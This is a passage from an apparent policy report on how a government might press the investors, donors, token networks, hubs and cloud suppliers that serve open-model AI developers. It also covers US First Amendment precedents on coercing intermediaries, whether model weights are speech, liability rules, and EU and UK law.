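Among diffuse AI developers, a company that sells access to a running model is the most like a forum. It has to be online whenever its customers want to use it, and it keeps paying for computing while they can't reach it. Its customers may also leave more readily than a forum's members, because another company can offer the same open-weight model, whereas Kiwi Farms' members could not find the same community elsewhere.

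The company would have less data to move than Moon did, since the 467-gigabyte version of GLM-5.3 is about one-fifteenth the size of the content he transferred. But the company would need a host with suitable AI chips, and such hosts are far rarer than ordinary web hosts. It could put a cheap server between its customers and the rented chips, as Moon did with his own machines, so that outsiders could not easily see which cloud company to complain to.

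## Investors, grants and donated computing power

A company that runs a model for paying customers often has to rent chips long before their payments cover the cost. A group that trains its own model has a much larger bill and may have no customers at all. Either may need money or computing power from investors, foundations, governments, companies with spare chips, buyers of crypto tokens, or fans who give a few dollars a month.

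### Venture capital

Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies and hope that a few will become very valuable. Investment in small open-model companies has grown quickly.

| Company | Date | Amount | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai | 2023 | $5.1 million | Andreessen Horowitz |
| Prime Intellect | February 2025 | $15 million | Founders Fund |
| Nous Research | April 2025 | $50 million | Paradigm |
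| Prime Intellect | July 2026 | $130 million | Radical Ventures, Nvidia, Intel, Dell |
| Nous Research | October 2026 | $90 million | Nvidia, Microsoft, Samsung and others |

Nous Research makes open models and an AI agent called Hermes. Fortune (2025) reported that Paradigm, which specialises in cryptocurrency, supplied almost all of the money Nous raised in 2025. According to Dina (2026), in *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses*, the October round reportedly valued Nous at $1.5 billion, and the company plans to spend the money on a version of Hermes for businesses.

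Prime Intellect rents out chips and the software to train models on them. It had raised just over $20 million in total after the first round in the table, according to its *$15M to Build The Open Superintelligence Stack* (2025). By July 2026 the total was more than $150 million, and Axios (2026) put the company's value at $1 billion. Its *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack* also reports more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualised revenue.

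A government can easily find these companies and their investors. The investors matter to diffuse developers mainly because smaller groups use the companies' models and tools. Prime Intellect's backers, for example, could ask it to check its customers' identities.

Investors may have reputations to protect. In November 2023, 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Invests in Civitai, Which Profits From Nonconsensual AI Porn* reported that the venture capital firm had not announced its investment, although its website listed jobs at Civitai. Civitai confirmed the investment minutes after the reporter asked. Andreessen Horowitz did not comment, and there is no public sign that it withdrew its investment or asked Civitai to change its rules.

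Civitai's computing supplier, OctoML, reacted differently, ending its contract after another investigation found that people were using Civitai to make images that might count as child pornography. Civitai looked for a new cloud company and told its users to complain to OctoML, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. OctoML could stop a service that Civitai used every day, whereas Andreessen Horowitz had already handed over its money.

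An investor usually cannot demand its money back. It can sell its shares to someone else, but the company keeps the original investment. Investors therefore have most influence just before a company needs another funding round, unless they also hold a seat on its board.

Investors also have more reason than a bank to keep a risky client. Suppose a firm has a one-in-ten chance of making $100 million from a small stake, an expected profit of $10 million. If the possible penalty is $1 billion, the firm should keep the stake unless the chance of that penalty exceeds 1%. The bank in the earlier example, which earned $100 a year from an account, would close the account if the chance of the same penalty exceeded one in ten million.

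### Grants, spare chips and public supercomputers

Grants can reach developers who have no company to sell shares in. In August 2023 Andreessen Horowitz announced grants for independent open-source developers, including one who fine-tuned "uncensored" language models and another who repackaged models to run on home computers. In June 2026 the non-profit Sentient Foundation began a $42 million programme of grants and investments for people building advanced open-source AI, according to *Sentient Foundation launches $42M program to back open-source AGI builders* (Turner, 2026).

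Some companies give computing power instead of money. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met on the chat service Discord, trained its 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX on 96 Nvidia chips provided by the cloud company CoreWeave. EleutherAI released the model in February 2022. Such a donor has unusually direct control because it can switch off the chips during a training run. CoreWeave does not seem to have used that control over EleutherAI.

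Stability AI helped pay for LAION-5B, an index of more than 5 billion captioned images that the German non-profit LAION published in 2022. LAION took the index offline in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found links to suspected child abuse images in it. No funder is known to have demanded the removal. Stability AI then ran short of money, and its chief executive resigned in March 2024. A group that depends on one donor can lose its computing power without any government pressure.

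Governments fund open models too. France gave time worth about €3 million on a public supercomputer to train BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers released in 2022. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle that publishes open models. A government can attach conditions to its funding without threatening anyone, but pseudonymous teams that strip safeguards from models are unlikely to apply for it.

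### Bittensor's tokens

Bittensor is a network that pays people in its own cryptocurrency, TAO, for computing and other AI work. *Bittensor on the Eve of the First Halving* (Moore, 2025) reports that the network did not raise money by selling tokens to investors before its launch. Instead, its software continually creates new TAO for contributors, who can sell it on exchanges. People who buy TAO therefore fund the network, though they may see themselves as speculators.

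In December 2025 the network halved the number of new tokens to 3,600 a day. The price was then about $272, as Weiss (2025), in *Bittensor, the AI-linked cryptocurrency founded by a former Google engineer, just halved*, reported:

3,600 × $272 ≈ $980,000 a day, or about $357 million a year

Bittensor had 129 active projects, known as subnets, which averaged about $7,600 a day each. Many do not train models, and some offer data storage or other services. The sum also depends on the price not falling when contributors sell their tokens.

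Each subnet has its own token. FalconX's *State of Bittensor* explains that under a system introduced in February 2025, people exchange TAO for the token of a subnet they like. This raises the token's price, and at first that price determined how much new TAO the subnet received. A large holder who sells can therefore reduce a project's income without anyone's permission.

A dispute in April 2026 shows how this might work. Covenant AI had used Bittensor to train Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model and the largest that anyone had trained from scratch on a decentralised network. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, announced that Covenant was leaving Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare accused the network's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of suspending new tokens for Covenant's subnets and selling tokens to put pressure on Covenant.

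Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend payments. He admitted selling some of his holdings in Covenant's three subnets, which he said were not running, and acknowledged that the sales had changed the subnets' payments. But he said the sales amounted to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

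If Dare's account is right, this is the clearest known case of a funder driving an AI group away. Even then, Covenant changed its funding source but not its aims, since Dare said it would continue its work on decentralised training elsewhere.

The US government could also pressure Bittensor's large backers. In 2024 the investment firm Polychain held about $200 million of TAO and Digital Currency Group about $100 million. Grayscale, a subsidiary of Digital Currency Group, sells a Bittensor fund to American investors and needs regulators' goodwill. If these holders sold under pressure, TAO's price would probably fall and every project would earn less. TAO fell 15% within two hours of Covenant's announcement. But the network would still create 3,600 tokens a day, and buyers in other countries could replace the sellers.

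### Unstable Diffusion's small donors

In December 2022 a group called Unstable Diffusion used the crowdfunding site Kickstarter to raise money for an image model without restrictions on pornography. It collected more than $56,000 from 867 backers and planned to train the model on 75 million images, Game World Observer reported.

Kickstarter suspended the campaign, and all the backers got refunds. In a statement that Kotaku Australia quoted, the company said that it had to consider the intention behind projects and that its decisions on AI might change.

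The group later collected about $26,000 in direct donations, less than half of what it had lost, according to *Unstable Diffusion AI*, an article by the cryptocurrency payment company Plisio. In April 2026 it was still receiving about $1,998 a month from 149 supporters on the membership site Patreon, and it had also begun selling subscriptions to an image service. Kickstarter's decision therefore cost the group money and may have delayed its model, but did not shut the group down.

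Kickstarter could stop all 867 backers at once. Pressuring them one by one would have been pointless, because each had only $65 at stake and little connection to the group.

### Which funders have most to lose

The table ranks the channels from easiest to hardest for a government to press. The ranking is a judgement, because there are too few cases to measure it.

| Channel | What the funder could lose | What its withdrawal would stop |
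|---|---|---|
| Public programmes | Budget and political support | Future grants and computing time |
| Donated chips | Large customers, access to new chips, reputation | A training run already under way |
| Venture capital | Other investments, regulated status, reputation | The next funding round |
| Foundations | Tax-exempt status, reputation | The next grant or instalment |
| Token buyers | Regulated status, for the large holders | Part of the token's price |
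| Small donors | Very little | Almost nothing, unless the platform acts |

The investors in the third row differ greatly in how much they have to fear from the US government. Nvidia, which took part in both 2026 rounds, has more to fear than a firm that only manages money, because it needs export licences for its best chips. Founders Fund has stakes in companies that depend on government contracts, including SpaceX and the weapons maker Anduril. But a threat to those contracts would have to be serious to outweigh the possible return from a company now worth $1 billion.

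### Laws that could reach funders

Designating a developer would be the most powerful tool, because it could cut off both American and foreign funding, as it did with terrorist groups. But the government needs a legal ground, such as support for terrorism or involvement in a foreign cyberattack, and publishing an altered AI model is not enough by itself.

Investment screening applies only when money crosses a border, so it doesn't cover an American firm that invests in an American developer. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign stakes in American companies. It might be able to examine Samsung's investment in Nous if that gave Samsung a board seat or access to sensitive technology. A separate Treasury rule on American investments in Chinese AI companies took effect in January 2025. As issued, it banned investments in companies that train models using more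 than 10²⁵ operations and generally required investors to report those above 10²³. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, at about 5.8 × 10²⁴, falls between the two limits.

Investors also face little risk from lawsuits over a company's models. Shareholders normally lose no more than they paid for their shares, unless they took part in the wrongdoing. No federal law makes them liable merely because someone misused an open model they helped fund. Congress could create such a liability, but investors would struggle to estimate the risk and might avoid open models altogether.

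Disclosure rules are also weak. An American company that raises money privately usually files a short form with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The form states the amount and names the executives and directors, but it does not have to name ordinary investors. In March 2025 the Treasury also exempted American companies from a law that would have made them report their owners to the government. A duty to publish the names of large investors would have revealed Andreessen Horowitz's stake in Civitai without a reporter having to ask about it. It would not affect a hobbyist who has no investors.

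### The price of changing a model and of making one

Most diffuse developers can do without any of these funders. The earlier example of fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 3.3 hours on one H100. At the 2026 price of about $2.60 per chip-hour:

3.3 × $2.60 ≈ $9

Training Kimi K2.5 from scratch would take about 4 million chip-hours on the same assumptions:

4.03 million × $2.60 ≈ $10.5 million

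| Job | Operations | Cost of renting the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | $9 |
| Small model from scratch | 10²² | $18,000 |
| Llama 3 8B from scratch | 7 × 10²³ | $1.3 million |
| Kimi K2.5 from scratch | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | $10.5 million |
| Grok 4 from scratch (speculative) | 5 × 10²⁶ | $900 million |

The gap between the fine-tuning job and Kimi K2.5 is probably wider than a million-fold, because the table leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, which cost a large company far more than they cost a volunteer. A hobbyist who needed 20 attempts to get the fine-tuning right would still spend only about $170.

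Unstable Diffusion's Patreon income would pay for about 230 of the $9 jobs every month, but would take nearly 440 years to pay for one Kimi K2.5. Even if a government deterred every investor and foundation, a hobbyist with an ordinary salary could continue fine-tuning.

The middle of this range may become more important. In reinforcement learning, a model practises a task and the training process rewards successful attempts. This can take far more computing power than simple fine-tuning, but much less than building a new model. Prime Intellect, which sells this kind of training, argues that reinforcement learning lets many more companies build leading AI systems. It cites the finance company Ramp, which trained a 35-billion-parameter model that beat Anthropic's much more expensive Opus at searching spreadsheets, though that is a narrow skill. If the most useful modifications come to cost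 $50,000 instead of $9, more developers will need a funder.

### Dependence on the firms that release base models

Developers who modify models cheaply need a good model to start from, and even well-funded companies build on other firms' models. Nous Research began by fine-tuning Meta's Llama models, and Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3 on a base model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

On this view, diffuse developers keep up with the frontier only because a few rich companies continue to give models away. If all of those companies stopped, today's models would remain available but gradually fall behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier in early December 2026, and without a better open release, that lag would grow to 458 days a year later. Hobbyists could narrow the gap with further training, though probably not for long.

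This argument is persuasive about future progress, but it is a weak reason for a government to press funders. Amazon can pay for its open models from its own revenue, and Moonshot can turn to Chinese investors. One company that kept publishing strong models would be enough to supply everyone else.

Covenant-72B suggests that a decentralised group could make some base models for itself. Covenant reported training it on about 1.1 trillion tokens:

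6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

The largest decentralised run used about a twelfth of the computing power behind Kimi K2.5, a leading open model. Small companies with rich investors could go further. Nous's $90 million would rent enough chips for about eight training runs of Kimi K2.5's size, if it spent the money on nothing else. Pressure on investors would therefore matter much more if the large companies stopped releasing their models.

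## What the US Constitution allows governments to demand of intermediaries

A government that wants an investor, a model hub or a cloud company to drop an AI developer can pass a law that requires it. An official can also write to the company to ask for this, without saying what will happen if it refuses. Or the company may drop the developer for its own reasons. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from restricting free speech, can limit both the law and the letter, but not the company's own decision.

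### A law, a threat or a company's own choice

Congress can place heavy duties on suppliers even when this makes speech harder. A 2024 law forbade app stores and hosting companies to serve TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, unless its owner sold it. The maximum fine was $5,000 per American user, and TikTok had about 170 million of them:

$5,000 × 170 million = $850 billion

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. It accepted that Congress wanted to keep Americans' data from the Chinese government, a goal that did not depend on the content of the videos. Apple and Google removed the app, then restored it in February after the attorney general assured them they would not be punished.

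Ordinary business rules raise fewer constitutional problems. In 1986 the Court let New York close a bookshop where prostitution took place, because the nuisance law had nothing to do with books. Courts would probably treat customer checks at cloud companies, or the November 2026 export rule, similarly. But in 1983 the Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell on a few newspapers. A computing rule that applied only to people who publish models might meet the same objection. Requiring hubs to identify every uploader would also burden anonymous speech, which the First Amendment protects.

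A customer has no constitutional claim against a supplier that acts for its own reasons. If the payment companies in the Civitai and Steam disputes were only protecting their brands, the developers who lost sales had to rely on contract or competition law. Such cases occasionally succeed, as in 2013, when a company that had collected donations for WikiLeaks won a contract case in Iceland against its card payment processor.

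### Banned books and a sheriff's letter

The main precedent on informal threats is Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of publications it considered harmful to the young. The notices mentioned the commission's duty to recommend prosecutions, and a police officer visited to see what the distributor had done. The distributor stopped selling the books. The commission had no power to punish anyone and said it was only giving advice, but the Supreme Court ruled for the publishers because the distributor had reasonably taken the notices as threats.

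Half a century later, Thomas Dart, the sheriff of the county that includes Chicago, used a similar method against Backpage, a classified-advertising site with an adult section. He had already sued a similar site, Craigslist, and lost. In June 2015 he wrote to Visa and Mastercard on official stationery, telling them to "cease and desist" from letting people pay for advertisements on Backpage. The letter cited the federal money-laundering law and asked each company to name a contact within a week. Within two days, both companies stopped processing payments for the whole site, including its advertisements for flats and jobs.

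In *Backpage.com, LLC v. Dart* (2015), Judge Posner wrote for a federal appeals court that Sheriff Dart had violated the First Amendment by pressuring card companies. A memo by Dart's staff had suggested giving the companies "reminders" that they could face prosecution, and a Visa employee wrote that the sheriff's messages "could easily be taken for blackmail". Visa swore that it had not felt threatened, but Posner thought an executive could be expected to say that.

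Posner also explained why such large companies gave in to a sheriff. Backpage's total revenue in 2014 was $135 million, about 0.6% of the card companies' combined net revenue of $22 billion, and the card companies earned only a small fee on Backpage's sales. They stood to lose much more from prosecution and bad publicity, which is the same calculation as in the supplier's model. The Supreme Court left Posner's ruling in place in *Dart v. Backpage.com, LLC* (2016). The ruling restrained the sheriff but did not require Visa or Mastercard to serve Backpage again.

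### The National Rifle Association and its insurers

In 2018 Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that regulates banks and insurers. Her agency had found that insurance sold under the name of the National Rifle Association (NRA) broke state law, partly because it covered intentional crimes. The NRA says that after a school shooting in Florida, she told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She also wrote to the banks and insurers she regulated, urging them to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA. Lloyd's cut its ties with the NRA. Together, Lloyd's and two other insurance firms paid $13.3 million in fines.

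In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that these actions, if the NRA could prove them, violated the First Amendment. A plaintiff must show that the official's conduct, viewed in context, could reasonably be understood as threatening government action in order to punish or suppress speech. An offer to ignore other offences counts as much as a threat to prosecute them. Vullo could criticise the NRA and pursue the illegal insurance, but she could not use her powers to weaken its advocacy.

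Because insurance is not speech, Justice Jackson suggested separating censorship claims from retaliation claims. Censorship stops someone from spreading a message, as in Bantam Books, while retaliation punishes someone for speech by harming them in another way, such as by taking away their insurance. An official can defeat a retaliation claim by showing that she would have done the same thing if the plaintiff had never spoken.

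The NRA still lost its claim for damages. Officials are immune from such claims unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. In July 2025 the Second Circuit's *Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo* (2025) held that earlier cases had not clearly established this for pressure on a speaker's business associates, as opposed to the speech's distributors. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision in February 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. A state official who did the same today would have a weaker defence because of the 2024 ruling.

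### Who can sue

Murthy v. Missouri, also decided in 2024, shows how hard it is to sue over less direct pressure. Two states and five social media users said that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning that they had not shown the kind of personal injury needed to bring a case. Each plaintiff needed evidence linking a removal to a particular official's pressure, and a real risk that it would happen again. The link was hard to show because the platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and had begun doing so before much of the pressure.

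An AI developer could easily face the same problem. If officials complain for months about "uncensored" models in general and a hub then deletes thousands, a developer who lost one may be unable to show why it was deleted. At the start of a case, an outsider usually can't get private messages like those that helped Backpage. Federal officials are also harder to sue for damages than state officials, so a developer suing them would mostly have to seek an injunction, for which *Murthy* requires proof of a future threat.

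A case is much easier to bring when officials act openly. In early 2026, after Anthropic refused to lift certain limits on military use of its models, the defence secretary declared that military contractors could not do business with the company. In a preliminary ruling, Judge Rita Lin found strong evidence that the government had broken the law and said its actions appeared to be "classic First Amendment retaliation", according to Reason's *Government Actions Against Anthropic Are 'Classic First Amendment Retaliation'* (2026). In October 2025, the attorney general had likewise said publicly that she had demanded Apple remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents. Apple removed the app, and the app's developer sued.

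The Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreign citizens abroad have no rights under the US Constitution, so the student in Cyprus probably could not sue if an American official had his models taken down. Americans who wanted to download the models might be able to sue, because the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information. The hub might be able to sue too, but it is unlikely to do so if it has just given in to the official.

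### A letter about an AI developer

Suppose a Commerce Department official writes to a model hub and a cloud company, asking both to stop serving an American team that lawfully publishes models with their safeguards removed. When judging such a request, courts usually consider four factors, none of which is decisive by itself.

| Factor | Suggests persuasion | Suggests coercion |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | "We hope you will consider our concerns" | "Confirm by Friday that you have closed the account" |
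| The official's power | None over the company | Decides the company's export licences |
| The company's reaction | Staff debate the request and answer it | Lawyers treat it as a threat and close the account at once |
| Consequences | The letter mentions none | The letter mentions a pending licence application |

A letter with every feature in the last column would probably be unlawful if the models count as speech. A letter with only the second feature would be a close case. The official could also phone instead of writing and leave no record, and the developer might never learn why its account was closed.

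Legislators have more freedom because they usually cannot punish a company by themselves. In 2023 a federal appeals court refused to act against Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had criticised Amazon for promoting a book that she considered COVID-19 misinformation. Senator Hassan's questions to Hugging Face in July 2026 were probably lawful for the same reason. The Intercept's *Court Ruling Against Chicago Sheriff Proves Thuggish Anti-WikiLeaks Blockade Was Unconstitutional* (2015) argues that, under the Backpage ruling, it was unconstitutional for Senator Joe Lieberman to press Amazon to stop hosting WikiLeaks in 2010. The ruling did not settle that question. As chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, Lieberman had more influence than most senators, but he could not have prosecuted Amazon either.

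The hub has the stronger protection because it distributes what the team publishes, as the bookseller did. The cloud company only rents out chips, so the team might have to prove retaliation. That would be easier if the official had complained in emails about the team's essays against AI regulation than if he or she had written only about what its models could do. Justice Jackson stressed that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment. If model weights are not speech and the official doesn't care about the team's opinions, the team may have no First Amendment claim.

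### Whether model weights are speech

No court appears to have ruled on whether weights are speech. The closest cases concern encryption programs, which the US government once treated as weapons for export purposes. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish one he had written as a graduate student, and officials told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him, reasoning that programmers use source code (the form of a program that people write and read) to explain ideas to each other. The panel found that the licence was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing, and that it lacked firm deadlines and proper court review. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's opinion, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing.

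Peter Junger, a law professor, won a more durable ruling from another appeals court in 2000. Officials had let him print encryption code in a textbook but required a licence to post the same code online. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may regulate what the code does if it has a good enough reason. In 2001 a third court applied similar reasoning to a program that unlocked DVDs, and upheld an order against posting it.

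The newest ruling is less favourable to publishers. New Jersey made it a crime to give unlicensed people computer files for 3D-printing guns, and the company Defense Distributed challenged the law. The case reached a federal appeals court after years of procedural disputes (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). In February 2026, Judge Krause (2026) ruled against the company for a unanimous panel in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Under her approach, code is not automatically protected, and its publisher has to show that it expresses something. Defense Distributed (2026) petitioned the Supreme Court that August, arguing that this conflicts with the rulings of other appeals courts.

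Model weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is. An article in Lawfare argues that they work only as instructions for a machine, since nobody reads billions of numbers to learn what a developer thinks. But the First Amendment protects recorded music, even though nobody reads the numbers in a music file either. The comparison is imperfect because a music file plays what its maker chose, while much of a model's output depends on the user's request.

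*Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) argues for protection on different grounds. People have a right to receive a model's answers whatever their source, it argues, and choosing training data and guardrails is a form of editing. If this is right, removing a guardrail is an editorial choice too. The editing argument fits a model trained to express a political outlook better than one altered by an automatic tool in 45 minutes, because the second model's maker may not have chosen any particular answer.

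These positions would lead to different results for a direct ban on distributing certain models.

| A court's view | What the government would have to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights are not speech | A rational reason | Banning models that can design a virus would be easy to defend |
| Weights are speech, but the ban concerns what they do | An important interest, and little unnecessary harm to speech | Banning models that write working attacks might survive |
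| The ban concerns ideas | A compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it | Banning models that praise extremists would probably fail |

A requirement to get a licence before publishing would also face the objection raised in Bernstein. Congress can order hubs to remove any model that it can constitutionally ban. But if the First Amendment forbids the ban, an official cannot lawfully get the same result by threatening Hugging Face.

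### Support for listed terrorists

The government can prohibit even some speech under the 1996 law against material support for terrorists. The Humanitarian Law Project, an American non-profit, wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a listed terrorist group, to settle disputes peacefully under international law. In 2010 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the government could prohibit this teaching. The majority deferred to Congress and the State Department on national security, and reasoned that any help could free the group's resources for violence and make the group look more legitimate.

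The ruling in Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project covers only help given to a listed foreign terrorist group or under its direction, and the helper must know that the group is listed or involved in terrorism. Independent speech in the group's favour remains legal, and the Court did not say that Congress could treat domestic groups the same way. A developer who fine-tuned a model at a listed group's request could therefore go to prison, but one who published a model for everyone would probably not be guilty merely because a member of the group later downloaded it. A cloud company that knowingly rented chips to the group would be very unlikely to succeed with a First Amendment defence.

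Sanctions such as those on Autistici/Inventati rest on a different law, which exempts "informational materials" such as books, films and recordings. In 2020 federal judges used that exemption to block President Trump's first attempt to restrict TikTok. The exemption might also let Americans keep downloading a sanctioned developer's models while banks froze the developer's money, but nobody seems to have tested whether model weights qualify.

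### When a supplier is liable for its customers

Governments can also put indirect pressure on suppliers by letting victims sue suppliers for what their customers do. Two Supreme Court decisions have made such suits harder to win. In one, Twitter v. Taamneh, relatives of a man killed by an ISIS gunman in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017 argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google had helped ISIS by letting it use their sites and not removing enough of its posts. The Court unanimously rejected the claim in 2023. It held that a company aids a wrong only if it consciously and culpably takes part in it, and that these companies had given ISIS the same service as everyone else.

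Cox v. Sony took a similar approach to copyright. Music companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who illegally downloaded over 10,000 songs, and a jury awarded them $1 billion in 2019, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case*. An appeals court later overturned the award but upheld part of the liability. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox, making a provider liable only if it intended the infringement, either by encouraging it or by selling a service tailored to it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but would have kept other grounds for liability, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision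 in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

The jury awarded about $100,000 a song. If Cox earned $600 a year from a household, a hypothetical figure, its expected losses from keeping that household connected would have exceeded the revenue once the yearly chance of being held liable for one song passed 0.6%. Under the new rule, that chance is close to zero for a provider that only sells internet access.

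A cloud company that rents chips to anyone should be similarly safe from most such lawsuits, even if it receives complaints about a customer. A hub that advertised a section of models for hacking would be at greater risk, because that section would look tailored to crime. The Supreme Court drew a comparable line in older criminal cases. In 1940 it cleared merchants who had sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers, but in 1943 it upheld the conviction of a drug company that had sold a country doctor far more morphine than his patients could need. Computing power is more like sugar and a model built for hacking is more like morphine, although selling such a model is not generally illegal.

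Section 230, a 1996 law that shields websites from many lawsuits over content their users supply, also protects hubs. It does not prevent federal prosecutions, and it may not cover text or images that a model generates on the hub's own computers.

Congress can narrow these protections. In April 2018 it removed part of Section 230's shield for sites that facilitate prostitution or sex trafficking. The same month, federal prosecutors used existing criminal laws to seize Backpage, which the sheriff had failed to shut down. Lawful users were also affected, because Craigslist closed its whole personals section, including lawful dating advertisements, rather than risk the rest of its business. A law that made hubs liable for dangerous models would probably lead them to remove lawful models too.

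### Operation Choke Point and the fair-banking rules

American politicians had already fought over this kind of pressure in banking. In 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, which sent more than 50 subpoenas to banks and payment companies to find those that processed payments for fraudulent merchants. One small North Carolina bank paid $1.2 million. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many banks, had published a list of "high-risk" businesses that included legal sellers of guns, pornography and short-term loans alongside frauds.

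The department said it pursued only banks that ignored clear signs of fraud. Lenders complained that banks were closing the accounts of lawful businesses to avoid trouble, as the supplier's model would predict. The lenders sued under the constitutional right to due process instead of the First Amendment, arguing that regulators had ruined their reputations and caused them to lose their accounts without a hearing. A judge let part of the case proceed in 2015 but refused an injunction in 2017 for lack of evidence. The Justice Department ended the operation that year, and the FDIC settled in 2019. AI developers might have to use the same argument if courts decide that weights are not speech.

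In August 2025 President Trump signed an order on "fair banking" that told regulators to stop using reputation risk, the idea Vullo had relied on in her letters. The FDIC and another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued a joint final rule on reputation risk in April 2026. They were the first agencies to finish such a rule, though the Federal Reserve had proposed its own in February, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026).

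OCC's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026) explains that the rule bars the OCC and the FDIC from criticising or penalising a bank over reputation risk. They also may not push banks to drop customers over constitutionally protected speech or over lawful business that officials dislike for political reasons. FDIC's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026) gives 9 June 2026 as the rule's effective date. A company such as Venice.ai could benefit, but the rule restrains the regulators, so a bank may still decide to drop Venice. The rule does not cover card networks, cloud companies or model hubs.

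Officials have also begun pressing banks to keep customers. Law360's *OCC Says Big Banks Cut Off Customers Over Reputation Risk* describes an OCC report which found that large banks' policies on reputation risk had disadvantaged many customers because of their views. Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) reported in November that banking experts suspected political motives behind the report and said that reputation risk is real. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has promised its own crackdown on debanking, which may exceed its legal powers, according to Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test*.

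The same administration imposed the sanctions that cost Autistici/Inventati its bank, so it has not given up pressure on suppliers in general.

### The European Union and Britain

European law gives governments more room to act against a hub. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host can become liable for illegal content it knows about if it does not act quickly, so a well-founded complaint has more legal effect than the 163,000 notices Cox received. A separate EU law lets national authorities order a site to remove terrorist content within an hour, without going to court first. Police also routinely ask companies to remove such content voluntarily.

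Human rights law still requires any restriction on expression to have a basis in law and be proportionate. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey for blocking all of Google Sites to block one page. Closing a whole model hub over a few models could be unlawful for the same reason.

Under Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, if a site seriously breaks its duties, the regulator Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop doing business with it, and internet providers and app stores to block access to it. With a court's approval, Ofcom could thus lawfully do much of what the sheriff attempted against Backpage. The Act's duties mainly concern illegal content and material harmful to children, so a site that hosted only language models stripped of their safeguards might not be breaking them.
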